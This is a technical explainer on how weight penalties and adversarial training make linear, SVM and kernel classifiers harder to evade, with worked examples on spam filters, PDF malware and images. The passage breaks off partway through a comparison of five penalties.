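# Regularisation as a defence against evasion attacks on classifiers

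## Evasion attacks, poisoning attacks and regularisation

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate email, using a rule learned from labelled examples. An evasion attack changes an input after training so that the classifier mislabels it, as when a spammer rewords a message until the filter lets it through. Regularisation, an older idea from statistics, adds a penalty for large weights or complex functions to the quantity that training minimises. Practitioners mostly use it to improve predictions on new data, but it can also make a classifier harder to evade. This has been proved for linear classifiers under certain conditions. The connection is looser for deep neural networks, where the amount of protection a penalty gives can only be determined by experiment.

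*Wild Patterns*, a 2018 survey by Biggio and Roli, dates research on the problem to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a linear filter while keeping it readable. In practice, spammers used similar methods, misspelling words typical of spam and adding words typical of ordinary mail. About a decade later, Szegedy and colleagues found that changes almost too slight for a person to see could similarly fool image-recognising neural networks.

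### A linear classifier and its penalty

Take a filter that looks only at which words a message contains. Each word in its vocabulary is a feature: x₁ is 1 if the first word occurs in the message and 0 if it does not, and so on through the vocabulary. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b, the bias:

g(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

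The filter classifies a message as spam if its score, g(x), is zero or more, and as legitimate if the score is negative. Suppose the weights are 2.0 for "prize", 1.5 for "click", −1.8 for "meeting" and −1.2 for "attached", with b = −1. A message that contains "prize" and "click" but not "meeting" or "attached" has a score of 2.5, so the filter blocks it.

Training chooses w and b by minimising a sum over the labelled messages:

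total loss on the training data + λ × penalty(w)

The loss is large when scores fall on the wrong side of zero. The penalty, or regulariser, is typically the sum of the squared weights (L2) or of their absolute values (L1), and both are called weight decay. Without it, training tends to overfit, which means fitting accidents in the data. If "Thursday" occurs in three spam messages and no legitimate ones, a big positive weight on "Thursday" lowers the training loss but doesn't help classify next week's mail. With the penalty, a big weight is worthwhile only if it lowers the loss by more than it raises the penalty. The multiplier λ is the regularisation strength. If it is too high, all the weights shrink towards zero and the filter can barely tell the classes apart. Papers on support vector machines (SVMs), which find the boundary with the widest margin between two classes, often put the multiplier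 on the loss instead and call it C, so a small C means strong regularisation.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

The attacker's problem is training turned around: the weights are now fixed and the input varies. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, work that dates from 2013, wrote it as a search for the altered version x′ of a malicious input x that solves

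minimise g(x′) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε

where d is some measure of distance and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. (They write d_max for the budget.) In the example, let the budget be two words. Misspelling "prize" so that the filter no longer recognises it takes 2.0 off the score and adding "meeting" takes off another 1.8, so 2.5 becomes −1.3 and the message arrives. With a budget of one word the best the spammer can do is 0.5, and the filter still blocks it.

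The spammer could stop as soon as the score dropped below zero, but Biggio and colleagues have the attacker seek the lowest score within reach, because a defender can catch samples just below zero by lowering the threshold slightly. Szegedy and colleagues instead look for the smallest change that alters the label. This is a natural way to measure how fragile a classifier is, but a spammer who can make ten changes has no reason to stop at two, and Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that attacks should be minimal.

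A budget alone does not describe an attacker. For that one needs a threat model, which sets out the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability:

- The goal in spam or malware detection is to have something malicious pass as harmless. As Vorobeychik, in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2023 overview, points out, only malicious inputs matter here, since the sender of a harmless one wants it to stay that way. In image recognition the attacker may want one particular wrong label (a targeted attack) or any wrong label at all.
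- Knowledge runs from perfect, where the attacker has the features, the learning algorithm and the trained weights, down to little more than the ability to submit inputs and see what comes back.
- Capability covers which features the attacker can change, in which direction and how far. It is often narrower than a distance limit suggests, because a malicious program has to go on working after the changes.

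Biggio and colleagues tested this on malicious PDF files, using detectors that counted how often each of about a hundred keywords occurred in a file's structure. Removing an object from a PDF tends to break the file, while adding one is easy, so they let the attacker add keywords but never delete them, and the budget was the number of additions. An attacker with perfect knowledge needed only 5 to 10 additions to get malicious files past a linear SVM almost every time. The attacker kept adding the keyword whose weight most helped evasion until its count reached the permitted maximum, then went on to the next. An attacker who lacked the trained model and built a substitute from 100 sample files labelled by the real detector did only slightly worse.

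Varying C made no difference to how easily the linear SVM could be evaded. This is early evidence that strengthening the usual penalty may not be enough, although it comes from one file format and a data set of 1,000 files.

The perfect-knowledge attacker is a worst case for testing, and many real attackers are cruder. Apruzzese and colleagues found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. However, a defender who tests only against crude attacks learns little about the next attacker. For example, Šrndić and Laskov at first found a nonlinear SVM for PDF malware almost impossible to evade, but later used the gradient-based attack of Biggio and colleagues to show that such detectors were vulnerable.

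### Measuring the size of a change

The choice of d determines which changes the attacker can make within the budget. Most of the research uses one of four distances. In what follows, δ = x′ − x is the change, and the email features now count how often each word occurs.

| Distance | What it measures | Words in an email | Pixels in an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of features that change | How many different words have a new count | How many pixels differ |
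| L1 | Sum of the sizes of the changes | Total occurrences added or deleted | Total change in brightness |
| L2 | Square root of the sum of squared changes | Nine new words once each cost 3; one word nine times costs 9 | Straight-line distance, small when many pixels change slightly |
| L∞ | Largest single change | The most that any one word's count moves | The most that any one pixel moves, however many do |

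If the features record only whether a word is present, L0 and L1 come to the same thing.

L1, L2 and L∞ distances can rank the same two changes differently. In a 28 by 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit, with brightness running from 0 to 1, changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an L2 distance of 2.8, and flipping just eight pixels from black to white gives about 2.83. But the first change measures 78.4 in L1 and 0.1 in L∞, while the second measures 8 in L1 and 1 in L∞. An attacker with an L1 budget therefore does best with a sparse attack, which changes a few features a lot and looks like scattered specks on an image. An L∞ budget, and in practice an L2 budget, favours a dense attack, which changes many features a little and looks like a faint blur. Each distance also has a dual norm, which determines how far a change of a given size can move a linear score.

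None of these distances measures exactly what people care about. Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no metric matches human perception perfectly, and a small distance between feature vectors cannot guarantee that malware still runs or that an email still makes sense. Vorobeychik observes that security researchers have tended to use L1 or L2 and vision researchers L2 or L∞, and attributes this more to habit than to any analysis of real threats. A result for one distance therefore may not hold for another, and may not describe a real attacker.

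### Poisoning, and what the attacks are called

In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds, alters or relabels training data so that the resulting classifier performs worse or behaves as the attacker wants. An evasion attack changes only the input to the trained classifier, not its training data or weights.

Terms for these attacks vary. In their textbook *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vorobeychik and Kantarcioglu (2018) call evasion a "decision-time attack" because it happens when the model makes its prediction. The current official terms come from a taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025, also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It divides attacks into "training-time" attacks, which include poisoning, and "deployment-time" attacks, which include evasion (identifier NISTAML.022). Evasion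 requires a capability the taxonomy calls "testing data control". A "white-box" attacker has perfect knowledge, a "black-box" attacker has minimal knowledge, usually just the ability to send queries, and a "gray-box" attacker falls in between. Backdoor poisoning involves both stages, because the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later puts the same pattern into an input to trigger the error.

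### Standard attacks and adversarial training

An attacker can find the best changes to make against a linear classifier directly from its weights. This isn't possible with a neural network, so attacks rely on the input gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each feature. Two gradient-based methods have become standard.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It computes the gradient once and moves every feature by the full budget ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss:

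x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

On logistic regression, a linear classifier, this is exactly the worst change within an L∞ budget. On a deep network it is an approximation, because the gradient may change direction after even a short move. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Whenever a step leaves the permitted region, PGD moves the input back to the nearest point inside. It usually starts from a random point within the budget, and it is often run several times. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from 100,000 starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at very similar losses, so they conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still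 describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

The same attacks can serve as a defence. In adversarial training, each round of learning first attacks the current model and then adjusts the weights to classify the altered inputs correctly. Mądry and colleagues express this as a problem with two layers,

minimise over the weights: the average of [ the maximum over permitted δ of loss(x + δ) ]

with the attacker's search on the inside and ordinary training on the outside. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a one-step version on handwritten digits. The error on digits altered by FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and in their enlarged network the error on unaltered digits fell as well, from 1.14% to about 0.78%. In that experiment, then, adversarial training also acted as a regulariser in the ordinary sense. On most tasks since, it has cost some accuracy on normal inputs.

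Those two error rates correspond to clean accuracy and robust accuracy, which any test of a defence should report. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget. The networks that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 kept a robust accuracy of 89% on handwritten digits but only 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, against the strongest attacks they tried. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against a growing budget, since a classifier that is more accurate at ε = 0 may lose accuracy much faster than another. For malware detectors the usual figure is the share of malicious files missed at a fixed false-alarm rate; that rate was 0.5% in the PDF experiment.

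Robust accuracy depends on the attack as much as on the model, so a weak attack makes a defence look stronger than it is. Neural networks in the PDF experiment seemed much harder to evade than SVMs, largely because their scores were almost flat over wide regions, which left the attack no slope to follow. When Biggio and colleagues changed the attack so that it also steered towards typical harmless files, it evaded the networks far more often. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own softened outputs, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then designed attacks that succeeded every time.

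Vassilev and colleagues list three classes of defence that have proved resilient. These are adversarial training; randomised smoothing, which classifies noisy copies of an input and returns the most likely answer; and formal verification, which tries to prove that no change within the budget alters the label. All three need extra computation and trade some accuracy for robustness. Regularisation is one of several defences outside this list. It is attractive because a penalty on the weights adds almost no computation to training, whereas adversarial training with a ten-step PGD attack needs ten additional gradient computations per batch.

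## Why penalising weights protects a linear classifier

When an attacker changes an input by δ, a linear classifier's score changes by w·δ, whatever the original input. The largest change the attacker can cause in the score is therefore the attacker's budget multiplied by a norm of the weights. This is why penalising the weights can protect against evasion. How closely the penalty matches the threat depends on whether the attacker has one budget for the whole sample or a separate budget for each input. The best-known theorem on the subject assumes one budget for the whole sample.

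### How far a change can move the score

Let y be +1 for inputs of the positive class (spam, say) and −1 for the rest. Then y·g(x) is positive when the classifier is right, and its size shows by how much. Call it the correct-side score. A change δ turns it into

y·g(x + δ) = y·g(x) + y·(w·δ)

The attacker can influence only the last term, and wants it as far below zero as the budget ‖δ‖ ≤ ε permits. A budget that permits δ also permits −δ, so the sign of y makes no difference, and the most the attacker can subtract is the largest value of w·δ. Scaling a change of size 1 up to size ε multiplies w·δ by ε. The largest value is therefore ε times the largest w·δ over all changes of size 1, which is the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖*:

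lowest correct-side score within the budget = y·g(x) − ε‖w‖*

If the attacker can raise or lower every feature freely, they can always reach this value but never get below it. With restrictions on the features, such as a word count that cannot drop below zero, the value is still a limit, but the attacker may not be able to reach it.

The dual norm depends on how one measures the budget:

- With an L1 budget, a unit of change to feature i moves the score by |wᵢ|. The attacker does best to spend everything on the feature with the largest weight, so ‖w‖* is the largest absolute weight, which is the L∞ norm.
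- With an L∞ budget, every feature may move by the full ε. The attacker moves all of them, each against the sign of its weight, and ‖w‖* is the sum of the absolute weights, the L1 norm.
- With an L2 budget, the best direction is straight against w, with each feature changing in proportion to its weight. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and ‖w‖* is the L2 norm again.

Take w = (3, 4), b = −5 and a positive input x = (3, 1). The score is 9 + 4 − 5 = 8. A budget of 1 then has these effects:

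| Budget of 1 in | ‖w‖* | Worst change | Altered input | New score | Budget needed to reach zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 5 | (−0.6, −0.8) | (2.4, 0.2) | 3 | 1.6 |
| L∞ | 7 | (−1, −1) | (2, 0) | 1 | 1.14 |
| L1 | 4 | (0, −1) | (3, 0) | 4 | 2 |

The last column is the original score divided by the dual norm of w, which is the distance from the input to the decision boundary. Doubling w and b doubles both the score and the norm, so the distance doesn't change. Small weights therefore don't protect a classifier by themselves, but they help when training must also keep the scores high.

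With two features the three norms are close together, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the L1 norm can be very large when there are many features. If a classifier has n weights of average size m, an L∞ attacker can move the score by up to εmn, which grows with n even though no single feature moves by more than ε. Their logistic regression model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on the original images and 99% after the worst L∞ change with ε = 0.25, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

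### A worst case that equals a penalty

Support vector machines train with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·g(x)). It is zero once the correct-side score reaches 1, and below that it rises by one unit for every unit the score falls. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, considered an adversary who disturbs the training inputs before the loss is added up. The adversary has a total budget c for the whole sample, so the sizes of the changes to all m training points may add up to no more than c. Suppose also that the data are not linearly separable, meaning that no linear boundary puts every training point on its correct side. Then for every w and b

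highest total hinge loss under disturbance = total hinge loss on the original data + c‖w‖*

The two sides are equal for every classifier, so the same classifier minimises both. Training against this adversary without a penalty is therefore the same problem as training with a norm penalty and no adversary.

Because the data are not separable, at least one training point is on the wrong side for any w and b. Its correct-side score is below zero, so its hinge loss rises by exactly as much as the score falls. If the adversary uses the whole budget c on this point, the score falls by c‖w‖* and the total loss rises by the same amount. Splitting the budget gains nothing, because a share cᵢ lowers the score of point i by at most cᵢ‖w‖*, and the hinge loss never rises by more than the score falls, so the rises add up to at most c‖w‖*.

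This example works through the arithmetic for four training points, using w = (3, 4) and b = −5 as before, with L2 changes of size 1. The point (2, 1) lies halfway between two points with the opposite label, so no line can separate the classes.

| Training point | Label | Correct-side score | Hinge loss | Score after a change of 1 | Hinge loss after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | + | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
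| (1, 1) | + | 2 | 0 | −3 | 4 |
| (2, 1) | − | −5 | 6 | −10 | 11 |
| (0, 0) | − | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | | 6 | | 16 |

An adversary with a budget of c = 1 for the whole sample raises the total loss most by using it on (2, 1), which takes the loss from 6 to 11. The formula also gives 6 + 1 × 5 = 11. Using the budget on (1, 1) would add only 4, and using it on (3, 1) would add nothing.

Both assumptions matter. If the data are separable, a classifier may score every point well above 1 on the correct side, so the adversary must use part of its budget before causing any loss, and the penalty overstates the damage. If every point is also further than c from the boundary, multiplying all the weights by a large number brings the loss to zero even under attack. Defending against the adversary then doesn't require small weights, but the penalty still favours them.

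Xu and colleagues chose a shared budget because they considered earlier robust classifiers, which gave each training point its own budget, too conservative. Individual budgets allow every point to shift in the worst direction at once. To cover every change the shared budget allows, each point would need a budget of c, so the changes could add up to mc, and the coefficient on the penalty could rise to as much as mc too. Their objection is reasonable for measurement errors, which are rarely coordinated. The penalty is the same whether an adversary may disturb only one training point, by up to c, or may spread c over all of them.

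SVMs normally penalise the squared norm. Xu and colleagues note that squaring the norm changes only the value of the multiplier, since the loss and the norm are both convex. Setting the gradients equal shows that if training with the penalty λ‖w‖₂² on the total loss ends at weights w, the same weights are optimal for the unsquared norm with multiplier c = 2λ‖w‖₂. A given λ therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed budget, and one has to train the classifier before computing c from the weights.

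### From training points to future inputs

The adversary in the theorem alters the training data and has one allowance to share across all the training points. In an evasion attack, spammers alter only their test messages, and one spammer's changes don't reduce the next spammer's allowance. Xu and colleagues mention spammers who manipulate test messages as a motivation, but they use the theorem mainly to explain why regularised SVMs predict well on new data. They pair each test point with a nearby training point of the same label and treat the test point as a disturbed copy. As the sample grows, almost every test point can be paired this way, so the penalised training loss limits the test loss. This argument applies to unaltered test points from the same source as the training points.

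For evasion, the score formula is more useful than the theorem. Give every future input its own budget ε. Each correct-side score falls by at most ε‖w‖*, and the hinge loss rises by no more than the score falls, so

average hinge loss under attack ≤ average hinge loss without attack + ε‖w‖*

This holds for any collection of inputs, separable or not. An input on the wrong side of the boundary has a hinge loss above 1, so the right-hand side also limits the share of inputs that an attacker can get misclassified. A defender who minimises the average training loss plus ε‖w‖* minimises this limit on the training data. The penalty therefore does defend against evasion, but the limit may be far above the loss an attacker can cause. In the four-point example, individual budgets of 1 raise the total loss to 16, while adding the penalty once for each point gives 6 + 4 × 5 = 26.

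### Penalty outside the loss, penalty inside the loss

The exact figure of 16 comes from putting the loss of score into the hinge loss of each point. The two training problems look similar:

penalty outside: minimise Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ·g(xᵢ)) + c‖w‖*

penalty inside: minimise Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ·g(xᵢ) + ε‖w‖*)

The second is adversarial training, which needs no simulated attacks for a linear classifier because the formula already gives the attacker's best result. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) prove a version of this for general convex losses in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*. In classification, their result covers any convex loss that never increases as the correct-side score goes up, including the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y·g(x))).

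The inside penalty affects only points whose correct-side score is below 1 + ε‖w‖*. If k of the m training points are in that range, the pull towards smaller weights has strength kε. When the classes overlap so heavily that no correct-side score exceeds 1, every point incurs the full penalty and the two objectives are equal for c = mε. A point that scores between 1 and 1 + ε‖w‖* incurs only part of it, like (1, 1) in the example, whose loss rises by 4 instead of 5. When the classifier gets nearly every point right by a wide margin, k is small and the inside penalty almost disappears, while the outside penalty keeps its full strength. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) describes adversarial training geometrically as shifting the data relative to the loss, and weight decay as changing the scale of the loss.

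Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that in logistic regression, the penalty from adversarial training can fade once the model makes confident predictions. They called L1 weight decay more "worst case" because its penalty does not fade in this way. They add that the fading is not guaranteed. A model that already underfits will have many points within the attacker's reach, and adversarial training makes the underfitting worse.

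With more than two classes, the outside penalty is even more pessimistic, because it allows for a separate worst change against each class's weights, while the attacker has to choose one change for all of them. Goodfellow and colleagues trained neural networks on handwritten digits and had good results from adversarial training with ε = 0.25. An L1 penalty on the first layer was already too strong with a coefficient of 0.0025, and left the network with an error of over 5% on its own training data. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to train but gave no regularisation benefit. The coefficient and ε aren't on a common scale, so the ratio of 100 between them isn't meaningful.

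Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, show that a penalty that fades still affects the classifier when the data are easy to separate. They study logistic regression under L∞ attack, on data that remain separable after any permitted change. Gradient descent drives the loss towards zero and the weights grow without limit, so the classifier's predictions come to depend on the direction in which the weights grow. Ordinary training converges to the direction with the widest margin around the original points, while adversarial training, for any constant step size, converges to the direction with the widest margin after the attack.

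A data set from their paper shows the difference. It has two positive points, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), and no bias term, and the attacker can change each feature by up to 1/4. Without an attack, weights in the proportion 2 to 1 give the widest margin. But the attacker can reduce the second feature of the first point to zero, which makes that feature unreliable, so the best direction under attack is (1, 0), which ignores it. With weights of length 1, the attack lowers the smallest score from 0.56 to 0.22 in the 2-to-1 direction, and from 0.50 to 0.25 in the direction (1, 0).

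Convergence is very slow. The distance from the final direction shrinks like ln ln t / ln t, where t is the number of training steps, and Feng and Paudice prove that this rate cannot be improved in general. A defender who stops training early may get much less of the change in direction than they would at convergence.

### Shifts of the whole distribution

Another line of research lets the adversary shift the distribution of the data instead of individual points. The Wasserstein distance measures this shift as the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. In *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017), Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani train models to minimise the worst average loss over all distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of the training data. If the adversary can change inputs but not labels, the familiar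 norm-penalised models are special cases of this method. The distance measure used for inputs determines the penalty's norm, and the permitted Wasserstein distance determines its multiplier.

For the hinge loss this removes the need for non-separable data, because an adversary who moves probability can split a point. Take a point with a correct-side score M above 1 and a radius ε. The adversary moves a share s of the total probability from that point over a distance ε/s, which uses up the budget exactly. The average loss rises by

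s · (1 − M + (ε/s)‖w‖*) = ε‖w‖* − s(M − 1)

and as s shrinks this approaches the full penalty ε‖w‖*, however large M was. So the penalty is exact on separable data too, provided that inputs can move without limit. When they cannot, as with pixels confined to a brightness range, it is again only an upper limit.

The worst case here is a tiny fraction of the data moving an enormous distance. An evader is nearly the opposite, with every malicious input moving a little. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, connect the two cases for linear regression, where the model predicts a number yᵢ and the loss is the squared error. They use Wasserstein distances of order p, which average the p-th power of the distance and so make long moves more expensive as p rises. The worst-case loss is then

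the maximum over t₁, …, tₙ of the average of (|yᵢ − w·xᵢ| + tᵢ‖w‖*)²

where tᵢ is the budget for example i and the average of tᵢᵖ may be at most εᵖ. At p = 2 the adversary can concentrate on a few examples, and the expression becomes

(√(mean squared error) + ε‖w‖*)²

With an L∞ distance between inputs, minimising this gives the square-root lasso, an established regression method with an L1 penalty. As p goes to infinity, every example gets its own budget of ε, and the result is adversarial training. A penalty outside the error term and a penalty inside it are thus the two ends of a scale set by how freely the attacker can transfer budget between examples. An evader who gets a full budget for each input is at the p = ∞ end.

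### When adversarial training gives the same answer as lasso or ridge

At that end, Ribeiro and colleagues compared adversarially trained regression with the two standard ways of shrinking weights: the lasso, which adds λ‖w‖₁ to the mean squared error, and ridge regression, which adds λ‖w‖₂². Squaring out the adversarial objective gives three terms:

mean squared error + 2ε‖w‖* × (mean absolute error) + ε²‖w‖*²

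The middle term makes this different from an ordinary penalty because it depends on how well the model fits. This dependence vanishes if all outputs yᵢ are positive, every feature averages zero over the data, and the weights are small enough that no prediction w·xᵢ exceeds its yᵢ. Every error yᵢ − w·xᵢ is then non-negative, so the mean absolute error equals the mean output for all such weights. The objective becomes the squared error plus a quantity that depends only on the norm of the weights and grows with it. For some value of λ, L∞ adversarial training then has the same solution as the lasso, and L2 adversarial training the same as ridge regression, although no formula converts ε into λ.

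These conditions are restrictive, but Ribeiro and colleagues also show that the solutions are approximately the same when the features are distributed symmetrically around zero. In data on 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, the lasso and L∞ adversarial training produced almost indistinguishable weights as the strength of each method varied.

Adversarial training responds differently to changes in ε than ridge regression and the lasso do to changes in λ. With one example, y = 1 and an input of length 1, the best weights are a multiple a of the input. Ridge regression gives a = 1/(1 + λ), which falls gradually from 1 towards 0 as λ grows. L2 adversarial training minimises (|1 − a| + ε|a|)², which is smallest at a = 1 for every ε below 1 and at a = 0 for every ε above 1. Adversarial training also has a threshold when the data have more features than examples. For every ε below it,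 adversarial training fits the training data perfectly and returns the same solution, the perfect fit with the smallest dual norm. The lasso and ridge regression reach such a fit only in the limit as λ goes to zero. In simulations with 60 examples and 200 features, Ribeiro and colleagues saw the training error drop abruptly at the predicted threshold.

Training with a small ε may therefore give no more robustness than training with a smaller one. This drawback is limited, because the smallest-norm fit is also optimal for training at the threshold itself, and in the experiments the threshold mostly rose with the number of features. The benefit depends on the attacker using the distance the defender trained for. If the distances differ, extra features can be harmful, which is one reason the choice of norm needs separate treatment.

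### Classifiers that are linear in a different space

A kernel SVM is also a linear classifier, but in a space of features Φ(x) computed from the input, which may have infinitely many dimensions. Training needs only the kernel k(x, x′), the inner product of Φ(x) and Φ(x′). The theorem of Xu and colleagues also holds in this space, with the adversary disturbing Φ(x) instead of x. But its first condition often fails, because with some popular kernels, including the Gaussian, the training data are always separable in the feature space. The penalty is then only an upper limit on the damage.

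A real attacker changes x, so the defender also needs to know how far a change in x can move Φ(x). For the Gaussian kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖₂²), an input change of length r moves the features by √(2 − 2e^(−γr²)), which is about r√(2γ) when r is small. A classifier that withstands every feature change of that size therefore withstands the input change too. This requirement is stricter than necessary, because most points near Φ(x) don't correspond to any input, so no attacker can reach them. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, call the resulting bound "often over-conservative".

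It can be useful all the same. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, extended the regression work by letting the attacker disturb Φ(x) by up to ε. The inner maximum again has an exact solution, (|y − f(x)| + ε‖f‖)², where f is the fitted function and ‖f‖ its norm in the feature space. Kernel ridge regression has the norm outside the error term. On the Abalone data set they compared the share of variance each model explained, where a negative value means that the predictions were worse than always guessing the average:

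| Training method | No attack | L2 attack, budget 0.1 | L∞ attack, budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression, λ from cross-validation | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature-space adversarial training, ε = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature-space adversarial training, ε = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Adversarial training on L∞ input changes | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

The last row is surprising, since that model was trained against the same kind of change it then faced. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the feature-space problem is easier to optimise. The comparison with ridge regression is weaker evidence than it looks, because cross-validation chose λ for accuracy on unaltered data, and a larger λ might have narrowed the gap.

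For prediction on clean data, the best training budget shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the number of examples n grows, because more data leave less to guard against. An attacker's budget does not shrink when the defender collects more data, so Ribeiro and colleagues recommend a fixed budget when robustness is the aim. Most people tune λ for clean accuracy, which tends to give a penalty that is too weak against evasion, and increasingly so as the data set grows.

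Yadav and colleagues' results for kernel image classifiers are consistent with this. Varying the ridge penalty hardly affected robust accuracy until λ was much larger than usual, at which point clean accuracy fell. Other choices mattered more. A shorter length scale, which makes the kernel respond to smaller differences between inputs, increased robustness. At an L∞ budget of 40/255 on images of handwritten Japanese characters, a Gaussian kernel classifier kept 73.4% accuracy when trained with the logistic loss, compared with 12.5% with the squared loss and 16.2% with the hinge loss. The logistic version was less accurate on unaltered images, and the researchers tuned each model separately, so the loss function may not explain the whole difference.

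## Which norm to penalise against which attacker

The dual norm of the weights limits how far an attacker can lower a linear classifier's score, so a defender should penalise the dual of the norm used to measure the attacker's changes to the input. That means an L∞ penalty against sparse attacks bounded in L1, the usual L2 penalty against attacks bounded in L2, and an L1 penalty against attacks bounded in L∞. Experiments on linear classifiers mostly support this rule. But an L∞ penalty produces a model that uses nearly every feature, and the rule's usefulness depends on how well the chosen norm describes the attacker.

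### One large weight or four small ones

Suppose two classifiers with four features both have b = −1, but the first has weights (2, 0, 0, 0) and the second has weights (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). An input whose features all equal 1 scores 1 on both. If the attacker sets the first feature to 0, the score drops to −1 on the first classifier and to 0.5 on the second. If the attacker instead lowers every feature by 0.25, both scores drop by 0.5, because the absolute weights add up to 2 in each case. Spreading the weight helps against an attacker who changes a few features, but makes no difference here against one who changes them all slightly.

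In this example an L1 penalty cannot choose between the two classifiers. It can when some features are more informative than others. Drop the bias and let the input be (1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4), so that the first feature is the most telling:

| Input and bias | Weights | Score | L1 budget to reach zero | L2 budget | L∞ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1), b = −1 | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
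| (1, 1, 1, 1), b = −1 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4), b = 0 | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4), b = 0 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.55 |

With the second input, the concentrated classifier is nearly twice as hard to evade under an L∞ budget and less than half as hard under an L1 budget. An L∞ attacker gains the same from a unit of weight on any feature, so the weight should go on the features that separate the classes best, which an L1 penalty encourages. An L1 attacker gains only from the largest weight. Raising a smaller weight up to that level doesn't increase an L∞ penalty, so training uses every feature that helps at all.

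### The older case for even weights

Researchers recommended spreading the weights before they had this explanation. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) considered words that disappear from spam and camera pixels that stop working. They trained an SVM to withstand having up to K features of each input set to zero. The worst deletion removes the K features that contribute most to the score for the correct class. In a synthetic test with 20 features, one of them highly informative, an ordinary SVM made more errors the more often that feature was missing from the test data, while their classifier's error rate stayed roughly constant. Training was slower because the number of variables grows with the number of examples times the number of features, rather than with their sum.

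Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, sought more even weights for email filters. *Multiple classifier systems under attack* (2010) examined bagging and random subspaces as ways to avoid giving any feature too much or too little emphasis. Both methods combine many classifiers trained on random samples, of the data in bagging and of the features in random subspaces. Russu's doctoral thesis at the University of Cagliari, *Secure Machine Learning Against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2017), describes the earlier criteria for even weights as heuristic and explains their success by duality. The largest weight limits what a sparse attacker can achieve, and an L∞ penalty tends to make all weights equal in absolute value.

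Globerson and Roweis had already objected that penalties that spread the weight are too generic. Their deletion model shows one reason why. If each feature is 0 or 1, an attacker who can change K features cannot make all K changes to the one with the largest weight, so the score can fall by at most the sum of the K largest absolute weights. This sum is the L∞ norm of the weights when K = 1 and the L1 norm when K is the number of features. The score of the concentrated classifier above can fall by up to 2 for any K, and that of the even one by up to 0.5K, so the even one has no advantage at K = 4. The case for an L∞ penalty is therefore strongest when the attacker can change only a small share of the features.

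### Five penalties under attack

Russu compared linear SVMs with five penalties: L2, L∞, L1, the elastic net (a mixture of L1 and squared L2) and a new octagonal penalty, named after the shape it has in two dimensions:

‖w‖₈gon = (1 − ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ‖w‖∞, with ρ between 0 and 1

The L1 part of the penalty pushes weights to zero and the L∞ part evens out the rest. The Cagliari group designed the penalty for mobile and embedded devices, where every non-zero weight takes up memory and processing time. It also corresponds to an attacker who can shift every feature by up to 1 − ρ and also make a sparse change of total size ρ. The penalty equals the most that this attacker can lower a score, because the two changes have separate limits and their largest effects add up.

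The tests used handwritten digits, with 9s altered to pass as 8s; emails from the TREC 2007 spam collection, described by the presence or absence of 200 words; and malicious PDF files with about 100 features. For each task Russu drew 500 legitimate and 500 malicious samples at random, split them equally between training and testing, and averaged the results over five repetitions. Two measures describe the weights of a classifier with d features:

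S = share of the weights that are zero

E = ‖w‖₁ / (d‖w‖∞)
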